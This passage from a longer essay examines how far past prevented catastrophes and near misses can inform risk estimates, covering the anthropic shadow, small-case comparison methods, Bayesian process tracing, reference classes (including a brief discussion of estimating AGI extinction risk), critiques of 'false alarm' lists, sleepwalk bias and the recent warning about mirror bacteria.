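The same method can show that a precaution was sensible even though nothing happened. In 1976 authorities evacuated part of Guadeloupe because they feared a major volcanic eruption. It never came, and critics long called the evacuation unnecessary. Woo cites a later analysis that estimated how likely the eruption had looked and found that the danger justified the evacuation.

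Someone has to estimate the chance that a near miss would have become a disaster. Weather forecasters can do this well because they have watched so many storms. In 2004, before Hurricane Ivan turned away from New Orleans, they at one stage gave it a 25% chance of staying on course for the city as an extreme storm, so a researcher can reasonably count it as a quarter of a disaster.

Nobody has enough experience with nuclear crises to know how often they lead to war. Suppose there have been 20 serious near misses in 80 years, or one every four years. If each had a 1% chance of leading to war, the average risk was about 0.25% a year. If each had a 10% chance, it was 2.5%. Since none of the 20 led to war, we can rule out chances above about 14% each at the 95% level. This limits the average risk to about 3.5% a year, almost the same limit as 80 years without war gives on its own. Counting near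 misses adds very little here without separate evidence of how likely each one was to escalate.

That evidence would have to come from the details of the incidents. Engineers estimate the risk at a nuclear power plant by listing the parts that would all have to fail and multiplying their chances of failure. Martin Hellman, who has tried to apply this approach to nuclear deterrence, notes that a cooling pump either works or doesn't, whereas crises vary in severity. An analyst of the Moorestown alarm would have to estimate how likely officers were to believe the report and how likely a president was then to act on it, and the second estimate would be close to a guess.

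Woo's examples also have a selection problem. Hurricane Ivan came a year before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, and a 1994 plot to fly a hijacked airliner into the Eiffel Tower came seven years before the attacks of September 11, 2001. The volcano on Montserrat later erupted. These near misses look like clear warnings partly because disaster followed. A fair test of the method would include volcanoes that rumbled just as often but have not erupted. Analysts also see only the near misses that somebody reported, and militaries can keep theirs secret.

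### The anthropic shadow

Some disasters would leave nobody alive to study the historical record, which creates a bias known as an observation selection effect. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this bias makes people underestimate the risk of the worst natural catastrophes.

They start with a simple model. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe struck at some time in the past, and Q the chance that humanity would survive it. Someone alive today, who knows P and Q but hasn't yet looked at the historical record, should give the catastrophe a probability of

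PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ).

Suppose P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, and imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. The catastrophe strikes 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those. Adding the 500 planets it doesn't strike leaves 550 with people, and only 50 of them, about 9%, have the catastrophe in their past. If the survivors on all 550 planets pooled their records and used that frequency as their estimate, they would put the risk at 9% when it was really 50%, too low by a factor of 5.5. The error grows as Q falls. When Q is zero, no surviving planet has the catastrophe in its past, however high P is.

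Ćirković and his colleagues use the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories that nobody could observe. For example, nobody will ever find a crater from a 100-kilometer asteroid that hit Earth in the last million years, because nobody would be here to look if one had hit. They conclude that estimates of catastrophe risk based on Earth's history need to be corrected upward.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) accepts that we could not discover such a catastrophe in our past, but denies that this biases risk estimates based on the historical record. The EA Forum's *Anthropic shadow* lists an earlier essay on the same side, *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022).

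The basic objection is that survival is evidence too. We can see how much this matters by keeping Q at 0.1 and comparing a dangerous world, where P is 0.5, with a safer one, where P is 0.1. In the dangerous world, 550 of 1,000 planets still have people, and 500 of those have clean records. In the safer world, 910 have people and 900 have clean records. A clean record is nearly as common among survivors in the dangerous world (91%) as in the safer one (99%). Because of the shadow, a clean record favors the safer world by a factor of only 1.09 for someone who takes survival for granted.

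But people are also more likely to survive in the safer world, by a factor of 1.65 (910 to 550). Multiplying the two factors gives 1.8. An observer who could never have died would get the same figure by comparing 900 clean planets with 500. So the ordinary estimate needs no correction once survival is counted as evidence.

An observation can be evidence even if you could not have observed the alternative. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they had missed on purpose.

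Defenders of the shadow could answer that if there are many inhabited planets, some will have survivors in either world, so the fact that somebody survived favors neither. A person who reasons as if she were a random member of whatever population of observers exists gets the weak factor of 1.09, while one who asks how likely this particular planet was to survive gets 1.8. Philosophers disagree about which way to reason, but the second seems more natural for estimating risks on Earth, and it requires no upward correction.

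How much this bias matters depends on the hazard. Ćirković and colleagues say it affects hazards that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, that occur with uncertain frequency, and that we assess largely from traces left on Earth. They list asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and extreme solar flares. Evidence from beyond Earth reduces the problem. Astronomers can count asteroids with telescopes and use what they know about nearby stars to estimate the risk from a passing black hole.

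Sometimes researchers can work around the shadow even when Q is zero. Physicists have asked whether a particle accelerator could set off a reaction that destroys the planet. One argument that it couldn't is that cosmic rays have been causing more violent collisions for billions of years and Earth is still here. Ćirković and colleagues reject this argument because nobody could have observed Earth being destroyed and lived to report it. They prefer a calculation by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, based on Earth having formed fairly late compared with other planets. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster could reach them. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that such disasters happen less than once in a billion years.

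The anthropic shadow makes little difference to most prevented catastrophes. Many people would have survived a flu pandemic or a worldwide computer failure and could have recorded it. Even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. If the chance of a nuclear war since 1945 was 50%, and the chance that such a war left survivors was 90%, then 47% of worlds with survivors would have had one. The years since 1945 without nuclear war are weak evidence of a very low risk mainly because there are only 80 of them.

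## How much can a handful of cases show?

Eighty years without nuclear war is a long series compared with the few prevented catastrophes that anyone has studied closely. Solomon wrote about five environmental successes, and most other authors draw on the same six or so cases. Even if these cases had been chosen fairly and every danger judged correctly, so few would support only weak conclusions.

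### What chance alone can produce

Suppose a researcher draws five dangers at random from a complete list and finds that people prevented all five. If the true success rate were 55%, the chance of five successes would be 0.55⁵, or about 5%, and at any lower rate it would be smaller still. The researcher can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is above about 55%. The result is still consistent with people failing to prevent four dangers in ten.

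| Successes in a row, with no failures | Success rate is above (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 31 | 91% |
| 59 | 95% |

None of this applies to Solomon's five, because she chose them for having succeeded.

Comparing successes with failures helps less than one might expect. Suppose all four successes in a study had a prominent scientist campaigning for action, but only one of the four failures did. If advocates made no difference and these five had picked their dangers at random, there would be 56 equally likely ways to choose five dangers from eight. In only four of these would all the successes and one failure have an advocate. The probability of getting this pattern by chance is therefore 4 in 56, or about 7%, which is above the 5% threshold that researchers usually apply. If one of the successes turns out to have been a false alarm and the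 researcher drops it, the probability rises to 4 in 35, or about 11%.

The 7% also applies only if the researcher decided to look at advocates before seeing the cases. More often, people read about a few cases and then notice what the successes have in common. Suppose there are four successes, two failures and 20 yes-or-no features unrelated to the outcome, such as whether the first warning came in an even-numbered year. Each case has a 50% chance of having each feature. A feature separates the two groups perfectly if every success has it and neither failure does, or the reverse. Each of these two patterns has a 1 in 64 chance, the same as one particular sequence of six coin tosses, so any given feature has a 1 in 32 chance of separating the groups perfectly.

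The chance that a feature does not separate the groups is therefore 31 in 32. The chance that none of the 20 separates them is 31/32 raised to the 20th power, or 53%, which leaves a 47% chance that at least one irrelevant feature will match the outcome in every case. A historian who considers 100 such features has a 96% chance of finding at least one.

The usual remedy is to test the feature on new cases, but there may not be any. Collier and Mahoney warn that random sampling may create as many problems as it solves when researchers can study only a few cases.

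### Connected cases

All these calculations treat the cases as independent, but prevented catastrophes are often connected. The Kigali Amendment is part of the ozone treaty, so two of Solomon's five successes came out of the same institutions. The diplomats who wrote the 1992 climate convention copied the ozone negotiators' approach of agreeing on a general framework first and adding limits later. Donald Millar, who helped run the swine flu program, had earlier directed the CDC's work on smallpox. The United States was heavily involved in all six of the familiar cases. If something about American government in the late 20th century made prevention easier, it could have affected them all.

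A formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. If every pair of cases has a correlation of r, then n cases are worth about

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

independent ones. A correlation of 0 means that the outcomes are unrelated, and 1 means that they always agree. With six cases and a correlation of 0.2, the formula gives 6 ÷ 2, or three. Adding more cases of the same kind would soon stop helping, because at that correlation even a thousand would be worth fewer than five. The 0.2 is only an illustration, and six cases are far too few to measure the real figure.

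Researchers also have to decide what counts as one case, and *What is a case?* (Ragin and Becker, 2009) describes that question as far from settled. Smallpox was still endemic in 31 countries when the intensified global campaign began in 1967. If we count the campaign as one success, it rules out only success rates below 5%. If we count it as 31 national successes, it rules out rates below 91%. But these countries shared vaccine, advisers and methods. A successful global campaign also can't include a national failure, because eradication requires every country to get rid of the disease. The World Health Organization gave up on eradicating malaria in 1969, and counting that campaign country by country would add many failures.

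### Lieberson's objection

In 1843 the philosopher John Stuart Mill described two methods that people still use to compare small numbers of countries. A researcher using the method of agreement looks for the only circumstance shared by cases that ended the same way. With the method of difference, she looks for the only circumstance that separates cases that ended differently. Solomon's search for what her successes had in common is an informal version of the method of agreement.

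Stanley Lieberson (1991), in *Small N's and big conclusions*, argued that such comparisons rest on four assumptions that rarely hold in social life:

- A cause always produces its effect, rather than making it more likely.
- Nobody has measured anything wrongly.
- The outcome has only one cause.
- Causes do not interact, so the effect of one never depends on another.

Lieberson illustrated the problem with two drunk drivers who run a red light. One meets another car at the crossing and crashes, while the other driver gets home safely. Since the presence of another car is the only difference between the two cases, the method of difference identifies it as the cause and rules out drunkenness as a cause. Similarly, comparing two campaigns that both had a cheap substitute for the harmful product could never show that the substitute mattered.

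Sekhon points out that a single wrong score in a comparison of cases can make a researcher reject a true cause, because the wrongly scored case looks like an exception to the rule. A study of eight dangers that records only the outcome and whether there was an advocate for each needs 16 scores. If each score has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 16 are right is 44%.

According to *The strange career of Millian methods in comparative social science* (2025), few social scientists had heard of Mill's methods in 1970. The methods became standard within a decade, although Mill had said that nobody should use them in the social sciences. He thought they suited chemistry, where an experimenter can change one thing and hold the rest constant.

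Experiments on people can't hold everything else constant, so they rely on random assignment. As Seawright explains, this makes the treated and untreated groups similar on average, and it works because the groups are large. If someone split six countries at random into two groups of three, a hidden feature that each country had a 50% chance of having would be equally common in both groups only 31% of the time.

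Defenders of small comparisons reply that critics have mistaken the purpose of these comparisons. Mahoney and Terrie (2007), in *Comparative-Historical Analysis in Contemporary Political Science*, argue that historians of revolutions want to explain why those particular revolutions happened, not to estimate a cause's average effect across a large population. A theory that has to explain every case completely will often fail when researchers add a new case, so Mahoney and Terrie think it is reasonable to limit the theory to a few similar countries. They also point out that statistical studies depend on assumptions too, which many researchers make without much argument.

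They add, as Dion did, that claims about necessary conditions don't need many cases. The sociologist Charles Ragin calculated that seven cases that all fit are enough to support the weaker claim that a condition is usually necessary, meaning at least 65% of the time. The arithmetic is the same as for a run of successes (0.65 to the seventh power is about 5%), so the cases must also be independent and fairly drawn.

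The reply works well for a historian who only wants to explain the ozone treaty. It is much weaker for someone who cites the treaty in an argument about a different danger, because that person is generalizing, which Mahoney and Terrie call "at most a secondary goal" of this kind of research.

### Qualitative comparative analysis

Ragin had tried to deal with Lieberson's last two assumptions in 1987, before Lieberson published his list. In his method, qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), a researcher scores each case on several conditions and makes a table with a row for every possible combination. She marks the combinations that went with success and uses the rules of logic to remove conditions that made no difference. For example, if campaigns against visible dangers with cheap substitutes succeeded both with and without a famous scientist, she removes the scientist as a condition. She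 might conclude that campaigns succeed when the danger is visible and a substitute is cheap, or when a rich country pays for everything.

Supporters say QCA can identify several routes to the same outcome and causes that work only in combination. Later versions allow partial scores, so a danger can be scored as somewhat visible. The method is still in use. *From Analytical Comparison to Configurational Causality* (Albayrak, 2026) discusses it alongside Mill's methods as a way to study complex societies.

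The number of possible combinations doubles with each added condition. Five yes-or-no conditions make 32 combinations, and six cases can fill at most six of them, so the researcher has to guess about the rest or accept a formula that does little more than describe the cases. A formula can also fit perfectly when all five conditions are irrelevant. Suppose there are four successes and two failures, and each case has a 50% chance of having each condition. There is a 78% chance that neither failure will have exactly the same combination as a success, and whenever that happens, some formula will account for all six cases.

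Tests of the method have found similar problems. In *Fuzzy Sets on Shaky Ground* (2015), Chris Krogslund, Donghyun Danny Choi and Mathias Poertner reanalyzed three published studies and found that small changes in settings the researcher chooses, such as cutoffs, could change which conditions appeared sufficient for the outcome. When they added randomly generated conditions, the method was very likely to include them in its results. In 2014, Samuel Lucas and Alisa Szatrowski tested the method on simulated data with known causes and reported that it did not reliably find them.

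Ragin and other supporters replied that Lucas and Szatrowski had misapplied the method, and that it requires researchers to go back and forth between the table and their knowledge of the cases. This is a fair description of how the best users work, and it means the table can't replace detailed study of each case.

### Process tracing

The best answer to the small-number objection is to collect more evidence from inside each case. In process tracing, a researcher tests a causal claim against evidence about each step in the supposed chain. For example, if public alarm led a government to restrict a chemical, officials should have known about the alarm before they decided, and their papers may mention it. Mahoney and Terrie compare this to detective work, where a single fact can sometimes rule out a suspect. They surveyed 107 articles in three comparative politics journals and found that more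 than half used process tracing.

In December 1966, William Foege was working on the smallpox campaign in eastern Nigeria when a missionary reported an outbreak. The standard approach was to vaccinate nearly everyone, but most of Foege's supplies had not arrived. He and his colleagues asked missionaries with two-way radios to find out which villages had cases. They vaccinated people in those villages and in places where the disease seemed likely to spread next. This approach, called surveillance and containment, became central to the worldwide campaign.

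One explanation is that the shortage forced Foege to improvise. Another is that he was following a plan, since the World Health Organization's 1966 proposal for the global campaign already called for finding and containing outbreaks as well as mass vaccination. Someone might conclude from the first that field staff need freedom to experiment, and from the second that campaigns need good planning.

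In a hoop test, researchers look for evidence that would almost certainly exist if the explanation were true. Failing the test badly damages the explanation, but passing gives it little support. In a smoking-gun test, they look for evidence that would be very surprising if the explanation were false. Finding it strongly supports the explanation, but not finding it means little. Likelihood ratios can express this difference, though the probabilities used here are rough guesses.

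| Evidence | Probability if the shortage was the reason | Probability if the plan was the reason | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine was scarce at the time (hoop test) | 99% | 50% | 2 | 1/50 |
| A letter from that week gives scarcity as the reason (smoking-gun test) | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.8 |

The vaccine was scarce, so the shortage explanation passes the hoop test. For someone who started at even odds, this raises the explanation's probability only to 67%, whereas plentiful supplies would have lowered it to about 2%. Finding a letter like the one in the table would raise the probability from 67% to 98%, but searching and finding no letter would lower it only to 62%.

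Foege gives the shortage explanation in his memoir, *House on Fire* (2011), but he published it 45 years after the events, and improvising makes a better story than following instructions. A 90% chance that he would tell it this way if it were true, and a 30% chance if it weren't, would give a likelihood ratio of 3. Combined with the hoop test, that gives odds of 6 to 1, or a probability of 86%. If Foege were also the only source for the shortage, this calculation would count his testimony twice.

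### Putting numbers on evidence

Fairfield and Charman (2017) set out rules for this kind of calculation in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*. They think the named tests are unnecessary, because evidence is always a matter of degree. They also insist on comparing an explanation with specific rivals, since nobody can say how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were merely "false". If two explanations could both be partly true, as the shortage and the plan could, a researcher should add their combination as a third.

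To describe the strength of evidence, they borrow the decibel scale from sound:

weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

A ratio of 10 is 10 decibels, and a ratio of 1,000 is 30 decibels. They suggest 30 decibels as a rough standard for decisive evidence. The political scientist Andrew Bennett had illustrated a smoking gun with evidence that had a 20% probability if a hypothesis was true and 5% if it was false. That ratio of 4 is only 6 decibels, which they consider noticeable but not decisive. The imaginary letter about the vaccine would reach 13 decibels.

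Their main example is a 2005 reform in Chile that ended a tax subsidy for the rich. Tasha Fairfield had argued that the right-wing opposition accepted it because the president publicly linked the subsidy to inequality during an election campaign. Two rival explanations are that Chile's party system encouraged compromise and that the right's wealthy supporters had less to lose by 2005. Members of the governing coalition told Fairfield that the right had blocked the same measure several times before. Since the party system hadn't changed, Fairfield and Charman judged this evidence 1,000 times as likely under her explanation as under the first rival, but only twice as likely as under the second. In other interviews, the former president and a finance ministry official credited the public appeal. Fairfield and Charman judged this testimony 10 times as likely under her explanation as under either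 rival.

A reader who first thought the three explanations equally likely would now give Fairfield's a probability of 95%. But politicians like to take credit for their successes, so the reader might trust the interviews less. Giving them a ratio of 2 would lower the probability to 80%.

The method's weak point is that these probabilities are judgments. A physicist can calculate an instrument's likely error, but no such procedure exists for an interview with a former president. Fairfield and Charman acknowledge this, and warn that replacing vague words with numbers may create false precision. They expect the method to help most when scholars disagree, because it shows whether the dispute is about a source's honesty, the meaning of a document or what each side believed at the start.

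Starting beliefs can matter too. Nina Tannenwald argues that states have not used nuclear weapons since 1945 partly because of a "nuclear taboo", a shared sense that using them is unacceptable. The main rival explanations are deterrence and the weapons' lack of military usefulness. Bennett gave the taboo a starting probability of 40%, while Fairfield and Charman say that three equally plausible explanations should get a third each. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise the first figure to 73% and the second to 67%. That difference is small, but a reader who started at 5% would reach only 17%.

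Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, defends the approach by repeating Macartan Humphreys's remark that it makes visible the judgments researchers had to make anyway. This is a good reason to write the numbers down, but they may still be inaccurate.

Humphreys and Jacobs (2015), in *Mixing Methods*, combine evidence from inside cases with comparisons across many cases. Their results depend on prior beliefs about how informative each kind of evidence is, although the data can change those beliefs. An online guide to causal models has a chapter, also called *Mixing methods*, with a simulated example that shows why the wider comparison matters. A possible cause and an outcome are both present in a case, and the researcher checks for the step that should connect them. Before the model is updated with data from other cases, the chance that the cause produced the outcome is about 50% whether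 or not the step is present. Afterwards, it is 83% if the step is present and 53% if it is absent. Even after the update, the step was informative only when the cause had occurred at random, which treaties and vaccination campaigns never do.

### How often a cause operates

If somebody found the letter and ten others like it, and proved that the shortage led to the new strategy in Nigeria, we still would not know how often a shortage has this effect. Elsewhere, a shortage may simply have left people unvaccinated, and nobody would have written a memoir about it. Even if Nigeria had been chosen at random from all the campaigns that ran short of vaccine, one case out of one would show only that the effect occurs more than 5% of the time.

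To estimate how often a shortage leads to a better strategy, a researcher would have to trace a fair sample of campaigns with shortages, including those that failed. That would be a lot of work. Fairfield and Charman's full analysis of the Chilean reform is longer than Fairfield's original article, which covered that reform and three other cases. Even if the researcher traced ten campaigns and found that this had happened in three, the true share could still be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

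## What can past successes tell us about a danger we face now?

An estimate between 7% and 65% is hard to use for planning, but many arguments from past successes don't depend on one. Foege needed only one success to show that global efforts are possible. Solomon used five to forecast progress on climate change, and a forecast requires much more evidence.

### Five claims and what they need

The table ranks five claims that people make about a present danger, roughly from the easiest to support to the hardest.

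| Claim | Evidence that would be enough |
|---|---|
| People can prevent a disaster of this kind | One past case in which the danger was real and the response stopped it |
| A mechanism can work | One case, with evidence for each step between the action and the result |
| A condition usually helps | Successes and failures drawn from the same source, and good reason to think that nothing else explains the difference |
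| Success has a certain probability | A complete list or a random sample of similar dangers, with the false alarms removed |
| A particular policy will work here | Evidence that the policy worked elsewhere, and that whatever it depended on is also present here |

Even the claim that a danger of this kind can be prevented depends on what "of this kind" means. Smallpox infected only humans, so vaccinating people could leave the virus without hosts. That success is much weaker evidence that anyone could eradicate influenza, which also infects birds and pigs.

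It is hard to show that a policy that worked against one danger will work against another, because its success may have depended on conditions specific to the first that people may not notice until they are missing. Surveillance and containment worked against smallpox partly because people usually passed the disease on only after they were visibly ill. People with COVID-19 often infected others before they felt sick, so health workers who waited for visible cases would have arrived too late.

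Sometimes a direct test can replace most of the evidence from past successes. In 2015 researchers in Guinea adapted the smallpox approach to Ebola by vaccinating the contacts of each new patient. They chose at random which groups of contacts got the vaccine immediately and which got it three weeks later, and the vaccine protected people well. The idea came from smallpox, but the trial was far better evidence that it would work against Ebola.

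### Updating on a shared feature

People often argue from past successes by pointing out that a present danger shares some feature with those successes. Suppose a historian thinks there is a 30% chance that people will act in time against a new danger. She then learns that 90% of past successes involved visible early damage, and that the new danger does too. How far she should raise her estimate depends on how common such damage was among past failures.

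| Share of failures with visible early damage | Chance of timely action this time |
|---|---|
| 100% | 28% |
| 90% | 30% |
| 60% | 39% |
| 30% | 56% |

For the third row, the calculation is 0.3 × 0.9 ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6), or 0.27 ÷ 0.69. A historian who has studied only successes can't tell which row applies. She doesn't even know whether the similarity should raise or lower her estimate, because the estimate should fall slightly if every failure had the feature.

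She should also count the features that the new danger lacks. If visible early damage was absent in 40% of failures but only 10% of successes, its absence would lower her estimate from 30% to about 10%, while its presence would raise it only to 39%. Advocates who list only the similarities between their cause and the ozone treaty can easily leave out the more important evidence.

Several similarities between a new danger and past successes may also be evidence of only one underlying similarity. If the new danger had three independent features, each 1.5 times as common among successes as among failures, the estimated chance of success would rise from 30% to 59%. But a danger that people can see is also more likely to feel personal and to attract news coverage. If these three features all reflect the same underlying one, the estimate should rise only to about 39%.

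### Choosing a reference class

The 30% also needs a basis, and the choice of reference class can change it a lot. Smallpox eradication was one of many vaccination programs, most of which have saved lives. It was also one of five completed campaigns to eradicate a human disease, and the other four, against hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria, failed. Both descriptions are accurate, but someone planning to eradicate another disease should probably start from a success rate of one in five.

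Choosing a reference class is harder for a danger with no close precedent. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for the risk that artificial general intelligence will cause human extinction by 2070. The starting estimate ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he chose and combined them. Comparing AI with known threats such as asteroids gave very low figures, while comparing it with the arrival of a more intelligent species gave some of the highest, because many large animals died out soon after humans reached their habitats.

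Even within one class, the estimated risk depended on what counted as a case. No invention has caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff used a standard statistical rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After n inventions without an extinction, the rule puts the chance that the next invention causes one at 0.5 ÷ (n + 1). That is about 6% after seven inventions and 0.6% after 81. His own estimates covered almost exactly this range, depending on whether he counted broad categories of threatening inventions or individual ones.

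Critics call such disputes "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering with another class that favors its view. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them at least shows which one a high or low estimate depends on. This is a fair reply, but it supports using reference classes to understand a disagreement more than to settle it.

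### Green and Armstrong's 26 alarms

People also use past cases to argue against acting. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, compared warnings about global warming with earlier environmental alarms. They searched the literature and asked experts to suggest similar cases. According to Green (2011), in *The Global Warming Alarm*, they collected 71 suggestions and kept the 26 that met three conditions:

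- The alarm rested on forecasts of human catastrophe caused by people's effects on the physical environment.
- Experts, politicians and the media endorsed it.
- People called for strong action.

Green and Armstrong judged that all 26 forecasts were wrong. Governments had acted in 23 of the cases, and the two researchers thought the action had done harm in 20 and no good in any. They predicted that the alarm over global warming would turn out the same way.

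Green and Armstrong (2014), in *Forecasting global climate change*, stated their conditions and published their list of cases, which is better than picking one embarrassing example. The problem is how they classified the cases. They count CFCs, leaded gasoline, asbestos, second-hand smoke and acid rain as false alarms. They write that no scientific evidence shows that lead from car exhausts did harm in practice, but many studies have linked lead exposure to lower intelligence in children. They also object to the ozone warning because the sea releases 400 times as much chlorine as CFCs did at their peak. But rain washes sea salt out of the lower atmosphere, while CFCs don't dissolve and so reach the ozone layer, where aircraft measured the damage.

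They also made the mistake behind the preparedness paradox, because they treated the absence of a catastrophe as evidence that the forecast was wrong, even where governments had acted. Their method would count a catastrophe that was completely prevented as a false alarm.

In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, the statistician Gelman (2013) checked Green and Armstrong's scores for the two cases he knew about. One was radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, which he had studied in the 1990s. They gave the radon forecast −1 for accuracy, meaning that the effect went in the opposite direction, as if radon in homes saved lives. Gelman considered that a minority view, and said researchers believed radon caused several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. The other case was the supposed link between power lines and cancer, which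 he thought they should have scored as 0, for no effect, instead of −1. A reader of his post noticed that none of the 26 forecasts had been scored as accurate.

The way they asked for cases may also have affected the list. They asked experts for cases of "widespread alarm over predictions of serious harm", and people asked to think of alarms may remember scares more easily than warnings that everyone now accepts.

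By their count, 100% of past alarms were false, compared with 42% of Mazur's warnings and fewer than 5% of the claims that Hansen and Tickner checked. These figures measure different things, so their average would not be a meaningful rate.

Suppose we correct only the five doubtful cases above, so that 21 of 26 past alarms were false, and suppose the list were a fair sample. The odds that a new alarm is real would start at 5 to 21, a probability of 19%. If the scientific evidence for the new danger were 20 times as likely to exist when the danger is real as when it isn't, the odds would rise to 100 to 21, a probability of 83%. A poor record for past alarms is a reason to ask for good evidence, but we still have to examine that evidence.

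Green and Armstrong themselves predicted that global temperatures would stay within half a degree Celsius of the 2013 average for the rest of the century. In NASA's records, 2024 was about 0.6 degrees warmer than 2013.

### Alexander's reply

In 2024, the blogger Scott Alexander replied to a simpler version of this argument, which he often heard from people who were not worried about AI. They would name something people once feared that turned out to be harmless, such as coffee, and conclude that AI would be harmless too. He answered that people had also worried too little about tobacco and leaded gasoline. He argued that to use past scares as a rule of thumb, someone would have to show that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers. He suspected that nobody had done this and that it might be impossible.

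Alexander then found the same mistake in an argument from his own side. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms less than a day before Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction. People who worry about AI cite this to show that experts can be wrong about what is impossible. Alexander had liked the example, but came to think that, like the one about coffee, it shows only that a certain kind of error is possible, which few people deny.

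He also considered how the speaker had found the example. We learn almost nothing from a false alarm that somebody went looking for, because there was bound to be at least one. An example drawn at random would be slightly informative. This criticism is decisive against the coffee argument, but less so against Green and Armstrong, who tried to collect a whole class of cases. To answer them, a critic has to examine how they chose and scored the 26 cases.

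### Schubert's sleepwalk bias

A more hopeful argument is that people usually act once a danger becomes clear, so forecasts of disaster are too gloomy. Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, calls overlooking this "sleepwalk bias", because forecasters imagine people sleepwalking into disaster. His examples include Marx's forecast of revolution, predictions that natural resources would run out, and Y2K.

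He suggests two causes. The first is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. The second is that people confuse predictions of what will happen with warnings of what will happen if nobody acts.

Suppose the chance of disaster is 80% if people do nothing and 20% if they act in time. If they have a 30% chance of acting, the overall chance of disaster is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 80%, or 62%. If they have a 56% chance of acting, the overall chance is about 46%. In both cases, it is correct to warn that disaster is 80% likely if people do nothing, but 80% is too high as an overall prediction.

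A prediction can also defeat itself, as Jonah's did. Suppose a government will act only if forecasters put the risk above 50%, and that acting cuts the risk from 80% to 10%. Any forecast above 50% would lead to action and make the true risk 10%, and any lower forecast would leave it at 80%, so no single forecast can be right. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a response to Schubert, recommends giving separate forecasts for what will happen with and without action.

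Schubert's examples are disasters that people avoided, so they can't show how often people act in time. Readers of his post answered with counterexamples, including the First World War and the 2008 financial crisis. He replied that a disaster counts against him only if people had predicted that others would prevent it. He was right, but his own examples have to meet the same standard. Suppose forecasters warned of 100 disasters, and people avoided 80 of them but 20 happened. The forecasters were too pessimistic if they had given each disaster a 40% chance, but too optimistic if they had given each a 10% chance. Another reader pointed out that testing Schubert's idea would take a representative sample of predictions, which would be hard to collect.

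Schubert limited his claim carefully. He called the bias one reason for less worry that stronger reasons might outweigh, and warned that optimistic forecasts could also defeat themselves if people relaxed. He later listed circumstances in which people are more likely to sleepwalk:

- The disaster comes too quickly for people to react.
- They can't easily see whether it is coming.
- Voters can see it, but other problems seem more urgent.
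- Countries are in conflict, or each leaves the work to the others.
- The problem is technically harder than people expected.

These conditions make the argument more useful because someone can check them before the outcome is known. They are still hypotheses, and a critic could apply them loosely enough to explain any result.

*My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) extends Schubert's argument to AI. It cites President Biden's executive order on AI and a British summit on AI safety as signs that societies were responding. These are good evidence that governments had noticed the risk, but weaker evidence that governments would prevent a disaster. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues instead that people will get used to small incidents and that a clear warning may never come. The disagreement is largely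 about whether Schubert's first two circumstances apply to AI, and examples of people responding to slow, visible dangers can't settle it.

### Mirror bacteria and Asilomar

We can apply the ranking to a recent warning about mirror bacteria, whose outcome is not yet known. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, while their most important sugars are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. The immune system recognizes microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so it might fail to detect one.

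In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, and published a 299-page technical report with their reasons. They thought the ability to make one was "at least a decade away", according to the Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Several had once hoped to create mirror organisms, but changed their minds after studying the risks.

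The response to the warning about mirror life has been quick. In February 2025 researchers discussed the danger at Asilomar, 50 years after the recombinant DNA meeting there. Scientists behind the warning wrote in Think Global Health that nearly 100 people had since signed a statement opposing the creation of mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would be safe. As far as they knew, all work aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. A German government advisory committee on biological safety reviewed the analysis and supported its main findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a policy research institute. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news article, reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers issued their own warning in 2026, and that in July the research organization RAND proposed a strategy to stop anyone in the world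 from creating mirror life.

Scientists still disagree about the danger. KZ24 notes that British government advisers thought a mirror structure might help a bacterium evade the immune system but make it harder for it to infect cells. At a meeting described in the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), 36% of participants said they didn't know how risky it would be to create mirror life, while 61% thought it would be at least moderately risky. Only 27% wanted to prohibit research aimed at creating it, 31% opposed a ban, and the rest were unsure. But 80% thought governments should already be considering regulation.

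The 1975 Asilomar meeting supports the claim that scientists can hold back their own research. Some had agreed in 1974 to pause certain experiments, and they kept to this until the meeting replaced the pause with safety rules. Asilomar also gives some support to the idea that such restraint can come about when a small group of experts who know the technology see a danger early and persuade colleagues before much money is at stake. The new case provides direct evidence of this too, since several people gave up a goal of their own after examining the risks.

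The history of recombinant DNA research does not show that restraint prevents disasters. Later experiments suggested that ordinary recombinant DNA work was much safer than some scientists had feared, and the American government relaxed its rules within a few years. If there was little danger, we cannot tell from the absence of an epidemic whether the rules would have stopped one.

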